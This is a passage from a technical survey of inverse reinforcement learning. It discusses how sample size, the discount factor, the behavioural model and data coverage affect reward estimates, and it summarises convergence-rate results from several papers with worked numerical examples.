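The proof therefore relies on demonstrators who are nearly indifferent, such as the earlier one who goes to B 50.1% of the time. If an algorithm pools the choices from both states, it gets this demonstrator's preference backwards whenever "go to A" is the more common action in the sample. This happens in 49% of samples of 101 choices, 42% of samples of 10,001, and 2% of samples of about a million. For a demonstrator who goes to B 73% of the time, it happens in only 5% of samples of 11 choices.

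Learning the 50.1% demonstrator's preference backwards is a complete failure by STARC distance, which ignores scale, but it loses little value in absolute terms. With β = 1, the gap between the two actions is 0.004, so the best and worst policies differ in value by only about 0.04. The error becomes serious if someone multiplies the learned reward by a large number or uses its sign to decide what the demonstrator wants.

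Skalse and Abate consider rewards close to zero unlikely, both as true rewards and as an algorithm's output. Requiring every reward to have the same norm does not exclude the problem, because shaping can make up the rest of the norm. For example, the pure shaping reward (0, 9, −10, −1) has a norm of 13.5 and makes all policies equally good. Adding a thousandth of the original reward's standardised form makes going to B slightly better, and subtracting it makes going to A slightly better. The two resulting rewards have the same norm and opposite rankings, yet the predicted chances of going to B are 50.03% and 49.97%.

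A minimum size would have to apply to what remains after removing shaping and successor redistribution. Even that would not be enough, because very large rewards cause a similar problem. If both the original reward and the exit penalty are multiplied by 10, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with the first reward leaves B about once in 22,000 choices, and one with the second practically never does. Their action probabilities differ by less than 0.005 percentage points, but the distance between the rewards is still 0.57.

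If what remains has both a minimum and a maximum size, a sufficiently small error in the policy does guarantee a small error in the reward. The observer needs to know those limits in advance, and the algorithm has to stay within them. How small the policy error must be depends on the limits and the environment.

### Planning over a shorter horizon

The discount factor is another source of bias in small samples. Xu and colleagues found that deliberately using a wrong discount factor can help, although Skalse and Abate's results suggest that a wrong one is dangerous. Xu and colleagues allowed the algorithm to use a discount factor γ̂ below the true value γ₀, both to learn the reward and to compute a policy from it, and then judged the policy by the true reward and discount factor. They therefore tested how well the learned reward works with γ̂, not how good it is on its own.

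They explain the benefit as a trade-off. A high discount factor lets distant rewards override immediate ones, so more policies can be optimal. If we fix which action has the highest immediate reward in each state, only one policy can be optimal at a discount factor of zero, and raising the discount factor can only add more. Having more candidate policies makes it easier to fit chance patterns in the sample. A low discount factor avoids this, but it ignores later consequences that the demonstrator cares about.

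Their main theorem expresses this as a bound on the loss in value. With N recorded choices, |S| states and |Π| possible optimal policies, the loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

2R_max/(1 − γ̂)² × √(log(|S||Π|/2δ)/(2N)) + R_max(γ₀ − γ̂)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂)).

The first term grows with γ̂ and the second shrinks, so the best value can lie in between.

The bound is too loose to explain results from small samples. With 100 states, 100 recorded choices, γ₀ = 0.99 and 95% confidence, its lowest value is more than 99% of the largest loss possible, even if |Π| is 1. The proof is also in doubt, because the appendices of *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derive an error that grows as √N, while the error in the theorem shrinks as 1/√N.

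The proof measures how far the true reward is from the *nearest* reward that fits the sample. Because the demonstrator in this analysis always takes the optimal action, the true reward itself fits every sample and that distance is zero. Small samples cause errors because the algorithm returns some other reward that fits, and the bound does not apply to that reward. The preprint acknowledges that the error in the returned reward can differ from the error in the bound.

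The experiments are better evidence. Xu and colleagues used four kinds of grid, each with nine actions and a 10% chance of a random move:

| Task | Size | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld-simple | 10 × 10 | 1 at each of 4 goals |
| Gridworld-hard | 15 × 15 | 1 at each of 6 goals |
| Objectworld-linear | 10 × 10 | 3 or 1 at each of 10 objects, depending on colour |
| Objectworld-nonlinear | 10 × 10 | 1, 0 or −1, depending on the colours of nearby objects |

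They created ten random environments of each kind and varied the number of recorded choices relative to the number of states. They tested the adapted linear programme with a true discount factor of 0.99 and the 2008 maximum entropy method with a true horizon of 20 steps. They scored each method by counting the states in which the learned policy's action differed from the expert's.

In all four tasks and with every amount of data, both methods made the fewest errors when the horizon was shorter than the true one. The best horizon was fairly long with the least data, fell sharply as data increased, and then rose again. Xu and colleagues suggest that a long horizon helps at first because it extends the few known choices to nearby unobserved states. The theorem does not predict this initial benefit, since its first term would favour the shortest horizons when data are scarcest.

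Cross-validation can estimate the best discount factor when it is unknown. Xu and colleagues drew 20 values at random between zero and γ₀, learned a reward with each from 80% of the data, and kept the value whose reward best predicted the remaining 20%. The resulting policies were nearly as good as those from a discount factor chosen with full knowledge of the expert's policy, and better than those from the true discount factor.

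The horizon is a fairly convincing explanation for the linear programme's results, because the researchers had removed the usual penalty on large rewards, which could have affected the comparison. The maximum entropy results are harder to interpret. For each horizon, the researchers collected new recordings of matching length and kept the total number of choices fixed, so 100 choices would make 20 recordings at a horizon of 5 but only 5 at a horizon of 20. Each recording began in a random state, so the data for shorter horizons were also more varied. Someone who already has a few long recordings might benefit less from shortening the horizon.

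The two methods also differed when data were abundant. With a short horizon, the linear programme made few errors because it could match the expert's choices state by state. The maximum entropy method made more errors, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its reward being a weighted sum of state features. More data would not remove errors caused by the features. With its best discount factor, the linear programme made fewer errors as data increased.

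### How estimates change as recordings get longer

More observations can temporarily move an estimate further from the truth. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans simulate Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. Working lowers her utility by 1, and finishing earns an unknown reward, minus a small penalty that grows with each day of delay. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all.

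The simulation compares two Bayesian observers. One assumes that Alice is optimal apart from softmax noise of unknown strength. The other also allows for hyperbolic discounting, which can make people put things off repeatedly.

| What Alice has done | Observer who assumes noisy optimality | Observer who allows for procrastination |
|---|---|---|
| Waited for six days | Very confident that the task is worth less than the effort | Not confident that she doesn't care |
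| Finished on the ninth day | Estimate returns to roughly where it began | Never became confident that she didn't care |

The first observer can explain the whole sequence only by assuming a lot of noise, and so learns almost nothing. The behavioural model causes this, not the prior, so a longer recording of this kind does not help. Steinhardt and Evans note that the difference between the observers would be larger if Alice had more days.

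The same post describes how a wrong reward can predict behaviour almost perfectly. Someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks the person enjoys boring tasks predicts the right action 99% of the time, and may do better than an observer who knows about the goal but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it.

The margin can be wide. Suppose the first observer gives the actual behaviour a probability of 99% on each boring day and 1% on the last day, for a total log loss of 5.6. The second observer's loss is higher than this if their model gives each day's action a probability below 94.6%. Recording more people with the same plan would multiply both losses by the same number, so maximum likelihood would still select the wrong reward.

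One objection is that the details of how people work would reveal their goal. Steinhardt and Evans consider this reasonable, but warn that models that leave out an underlying mechanism have sometimes predicted better than models that include it. They give the example of language models that predicted the next word better without representing the tree structure of sentences.

A huge dataset can also contain very little about each person. Suppose a million people in state A each choose once between going to A and going to B, and 80% go to A. They could all have the same reward, with a gap of 1.39, or 80% could strongly prefer A and 20% strongly prefer B. Single choices from another million people would not distinguish these explanations, but a second choice from each person would. Under the first explanation, 68% of people would repeat their choice, and under the second, almost everyone would.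 Steinhardt and Evans point out that internet services mostly record short snapshots of many people, while long-term plans show up only in long records of the same person.

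## How fast the estimates converge, and to what

Sampling error shrinks with more recordings, and convergence theorems describe how fast. An algorithm is *consistent* if its output approaches a target as the data grow without limit. Two consistent algorithms can still return different rewards because their targets may differ.

### Three targets

The table shows three possible targets for the demonstrator who goes to A 80% of the time in the two-state environment, with a discount factor of 0.9 and λ = 1.

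| What converges | Its limit for this demonstrator | What can still differ between consistent algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted policy | "go to A" 80% of the time | anything that shaping can change |
| A reward chosen by a rule | the one compatible reward that the rule picks | the rule |
| The whole compatible set | every reward that fits the 80% policy | nothing, if the behavioural model is the same |

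An algorithm's policy estimate can be consistent even if its reward estimate never converges. The algorithm could add a different shaping term each time new data arrive, and its predicted policy would still converge. A rule for choosing one reward prevents this, but the limit depends on the rule. For this demonstrator, the least-squares rule converges to a different reward than the rule that the rewards in each state sum to zero.

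### Convergence to one set of weights

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies MCE algorithms for tasks with a fixed number of steps T. It assumes that the observer knows λ and has N independent recordings, and that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features with bounded weights θ. It also assumes that any change in the weights would change the predicted behaviour, which excludes shaping.

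The target θ\* is the set of weights that fits best with unlimited data. For large N, the estimate θ̂ satisfies, on average,

(θ̂ − θ\*)ᵀ C (θ̂ − θ\*) ≈ d\*/N.

The matrix C is the curvature of the loss at θ\*, so errors get more weight in directions that strongly affect behaviour. The effective dimension d\* is the trace of ΣC⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance of the feature totals across the demonstrator's recordings. In a deterministic environment with a correct model, d\* equals λd.

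This approximation comes from classical statistics. The paper's main theorem gives a bound of the same order that holds with high probability once N passes a threshold. The threshold is higher when λ is small or when some combination of weights barely affects behaviour.

The theorem also covers the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the predicted trajectories from the demonstrator's, which is the average log-likelihood lost per recording. For large N, this divergence exceeds the lowest value possible with these features by about d\*/(2λN).

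In a deterministic environment with a correct model, no method can improve on the convergence rate for the weights by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this even for an observer who already knows the true weights to within an arbitrarily small neighbourhood.

### How many demonstrations halve the error

Suppose each recording in the two-state environment lasts ten steps, without discounting, and the only feature is 1 when the agent goes to A and 0 otherwise. With a weight of 1.39, an MCE agent goes to A with probability 0.8 at every step. The curvature is 10 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.6 and the effective dimension is 1, so the average squared error in the weight after N recordings is about 1/(1.6N).

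| Recordings | Typical error in the weight | Average KL divergence per recording |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.158 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.079 | 0.005 |
| 400 | 0.040 | 0.00125 |

Halving the error in the weight takes four times as many recordings, while halving the KL divergence takes only twice as many. Earlier bounds on the excess loss shrank only as 1/√N. With such a bound, guaranteeing half the divergence would take four times as many recordings. Guaranteeing half the error in the weight would take 16 times as many, because the excess loss is proportional to the squared error in the weight near the optimum.

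### Same limit, different estimates

With unlimited data, maximum likelihood is equivalent to the standard MCE method, which looks for the reward that minimises the gap between the demonstrator's recorded return and the highest achievable sum of return and entropy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the two methods can differ on a finite sample if transitions are random, because the recorded return then depends partly on luck, which averages out only in the limit.

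Suppose a taxi driver turns left on 80 of 100 trips, turning left reaches the station 90% of the time, and turning right never does. The only feature is arriving at the station. We expect 72 arrivals, but the actual number varies by chance.

| Arrivals at the station | Weight from maximum likelihood | Weight from the standard MCE method |
|---|---|---|
| 68 | 1.54 | 1.25 |
| 72 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 76 | 1.54 | 1.88 |

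A lucky run of arrivals raises the standard method's estimate of the driver's preference for the station, but it doesn't affect the maximum likelihood estimate, which uses only the driver's choices and the known 90% chance. The standard method's effective dimension here is 1.56 instead of 1, so it needs about 56% more recordings for the same accuracy.

However, maximum likelihood estimation from a finite sample is not always a convex problem in random environments, so a search may stop at a local optimum. It is an open question whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and fast to compute in these environments.

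### Estimating the policy first

Belomestny and colleagues analyse a two-stage method that estimates the policy by penalised maximum likelihood, then calculates the least-squares reward for that policy. The data are a single recording of N steps from an MCE demonstrator. The analysis assumes that every candidate policy gives each action a probability of at least α, and that the recording approaches its long-run behaviour at a steady rate.

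With high probability, the squared error in the reward, averaged over the state-action pairs the demonstrator visits, is at most a constant times

λ²(log(1/α) + 2) × (Δ + Kτ/N).

Δ measures how badly the best candidate policy fits, including any penalty on it. K grows with the complexity of the candidate policies, with the required confidence and slowly with N. The mixing time τ is roughly the number of steps before the starting state stops affecting the current one. For example, if an agent in the two-state environment leaves each state once in 100 choices on average, the mixing time is about 69 steps. In the bound, 69,000 of that agent's choices count for about as much as 1,000 choices from a process that mixes in one step.

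The rate is slower if the observer knows only that the action values vary smoothly with the state. If the state consists of m continuous numbers and b measures the smoothness, the squared error shrinks roughly as N^(−2b/(2b+m)). Halving the error itself then requires 2^(2+m/b) times as much data:

| Smoothness b | State described by 2 numbers | State described by 10 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 times | 4,096 times |
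| 2 | 8 times | 128 times |

Belomestny and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same exponent, even for an observer who knows the shaping term. The slow rate therefore comes from estimating the policy, and a different rule for choosing among compatible rewards would not improve it.

The upper bounds assume that the algorithm can calculate the least-squares reward exactly, which requires knowing the transition probabilities. If it must estimate them, further errors arise, including one whose bound in the paper includes a factor of γ/(1 − γ).

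### Convergence of the whole set

Defining convergence for an estimated set of rewards requires a distance between sets. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) uses the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. When this distance is small, every reward in each set has a close match in the other.

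They study an optimal expert in a task with T steps, n states and k actions. Rewards lie between −1 and 1 and may change from step to step. The learner can try any action in any state at any step, and the main theorems assume that it already knows the expert's policy. In the hardest environments, any algorithm that gets within ε of the true set with probability at least 1 − δ needs on average at least

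(T³nk/(1024ε²)) × (½ log(1/δ) + n/5)

samples of the environment. Sampling every action in every state equally often achieves the same rate, up to logarithmic factors.

The constants in the two bounds differ greatly. With 10 states, 2 actions, 12 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the lower bound is about 14,500 samples, while the guarantee for equal sampling requires 3.6 billion. Both figures grow about fourfold if ε is halved and about eightfold if the task is twice as long. The theorems are therefore much more useful for comparing problems than for deciding how many samples to collect.

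The earlier *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) set an easier target than the Hausdorff distance, which requires a match for every reward. It compared the sets using one reference reward from each. For discounted tasks, reaching the easier target with equal sampling takes on the order of γ²nk/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this by about 12,000.

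Restricting the rewards can make convergence less regular. Suppose turning left takes a driver to the station 50.1% of the time and to the ring road otherwise, while turning right leads to each half the time. If the driver turns left and the reward depends only on the place reached, the driver must like the station at least as much as the ring road. An observer who estimates the 50.1% chance as 49.9% concludes the opposite. A true reward of 1 for the station and −1 for the ring road is then at least 1 away from every reward in the estimated set, however close the estimated probability is to the true one. The estimate eventually converges, but no single rate covers all such environments. Metelli and colleagues find similar jumps when the reward must stay the same at every step, or when the expert's action must beat the others by a minimum margin.

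They do not address how a guarantee for the set relates to the single reward an algorithm picks from it. An algorithm that picked at random would return a different reward on each run, even after the estimated set had converged.

*Reward Compatibility* (2025) criticises the set as a target for other reasons. Learning it efficiently requires knowing which actions the expert takes in every state, and in large environments it requires stronger assumptions than ordinary reinforcement learning does. The paper proposes grading rewards by how incompatible they are with the expert's behaviour, so that a reward that almost fits is no longer treated the same as one that contradicts the behaviour completely.

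A less ambitious target is any one reward under which experts in different environments are all nearly optimal. In their 2024 paper on transferability, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that any method that reliably solves the ordinary reinforcement learning problem can be turned into one that reliably finds such a reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a guarantee for transfer to any transition probabilities, at a rate that does not depend on how many environments the algorithm can choose from.

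### When the data cover only part of the environment

Most observers have a fixed set of recordings and can't try actions themselves. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) consider two such datasets. Recordings of a deterministic optimal expert show what the expert does, and recordings of a *behavioural policy*, such as that of ordinary drivers, show where actions lead. Their coverage condition requires that, in every situation the expert reaches, the behavioural policy sometimes takes the expert's action. Using the expert's own recordings for both purposes satisfies this condition.

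Even unlimited data of this kind do not determine the compatible set, because they don't show where untried actions would lead. Lazzati and colleagues therefore estimate an inner set, which contains the rewards that fit wherever those actions lead, and an outer set, which contains the rewards that fit for at least one possibility. The compatible set lies between the two, and the researchers prove that no tighter limits can be learned from such data.

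If all the data come from the expert, the inner set contains only rewards that give the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action. An action with a higher immediate reward would be better than the expert's if it led to the same place, and the data can't rule that out. An observer therefore can't confirm that a driver dislikes paying a toll but pays it to save time later. Recordings of other drivers on the free road could settle this.

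The number of expert recordings needed does not depend on ε, because one sighting is enough to learn what a deterministic expert does in a given state at a given step. It depends on the rarest situation. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) uses a simple bound for the chance that N recordings miss at least one of the n states the expert visits:

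n(1 − p)^N,

where p is the chance that a single recording includes the rarest state. With 100 states and p = 1%, about 760 recordings bring the bound down to 5%. With p = 0.1%, it takes about 7,600.

The behavioural data must also determine the transition probabilities. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a sufficient number of recordings is of order

T³Z log(1/δ) × (log(1/δ) + n_max)/ε²,

plus a term for the rarest state-action pair. Z counts the combinations of state, action and step that the behavioural policy reaches, and n_max is the largest number of states it can reach at any one step. Here ε limits an error that gives more weight to pairs the behavioural policy visits often.

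A second algorithm guarantees, with high probability, that the estimated inner set contains only compatible rewards and the estimated outer set contains all of them. A user can therefore classify a reward from any IRL algorithm as compatible, incompatible or undecided. The extra guarantee adds a term that grows as T⁶/ε² and is larger if the behavioural policy rarely takes some of the expert's actions.

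In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023) prove that offline IRL is possible with a polynomial number of samples. Lazzati and colleagues point out that when the data cover only part of the environment, this guarantee holds only if the behavioural policy is close enough to the expert's.

### Optimisation steps

Some convergence theorems concern computing time instead of data. Zeng and colleagues alternate between improving the policy once and taking one gradient step on the reward. After K such rounds, with a step size proportional to 1/√K, the average squared gradient of the likelihood is of order 1/√K, and so is the average gap between the current policy's log-probabilities and those of the optimal policy for the current reward, so halving either bound takes four times as many rounds.

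More rounds do not correct errors that come from a small sample.

### What the rates leave out

A convergence rate such as 1/√N omits constants, which can be large. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* bounds how much errors in the estimated log-probabilities can grow when an algorithm converts them into a reward. For the 80% demonstrator and the rule that rewards in each state add up to zero, the bound allows the error to grow 47-fold at a discount factor of 0.9 and nearly 500-fold at 0.99. A direct calculation for this two-state environment shows that the error grows at most about twofold at either discount factor. The bound is much larger because it also covers environments in which errors accumulate over many steps, which doesn't happen here.

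Rare actions are a more practical problem because they make the estimate less accurate. In the example with one feature, the squared error is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of going to A. If the demonstrator takes one of the actions only once in 1,000 choices, reaching the same accuracy takes 160 times as much data as when p is 80%.

An algorithm that assumes the wrong model of the demonstrator's behaviour can converge as fast as one that assumes the right model, but to a reward function the demonstrator does not have.

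The estimates also converge when none of the allowed rewards can reproduce the policy, but only to the best fit. For the demonstrator who goes to A 80% of the time from A and 50% from B, a single feature for going to A gives the compromise prediction of 71% described earlier. The effective dimension rises from 1 to about 1.86, so the algorithm needs more data to converge to this incorrect prediction. Even at the best fit, the KL divergence is 0.043 per choice. Sampling error adds about 0.93 divided by the number of choices, so after roughly 20 choices, most of the remaining error comes from the missing feature.
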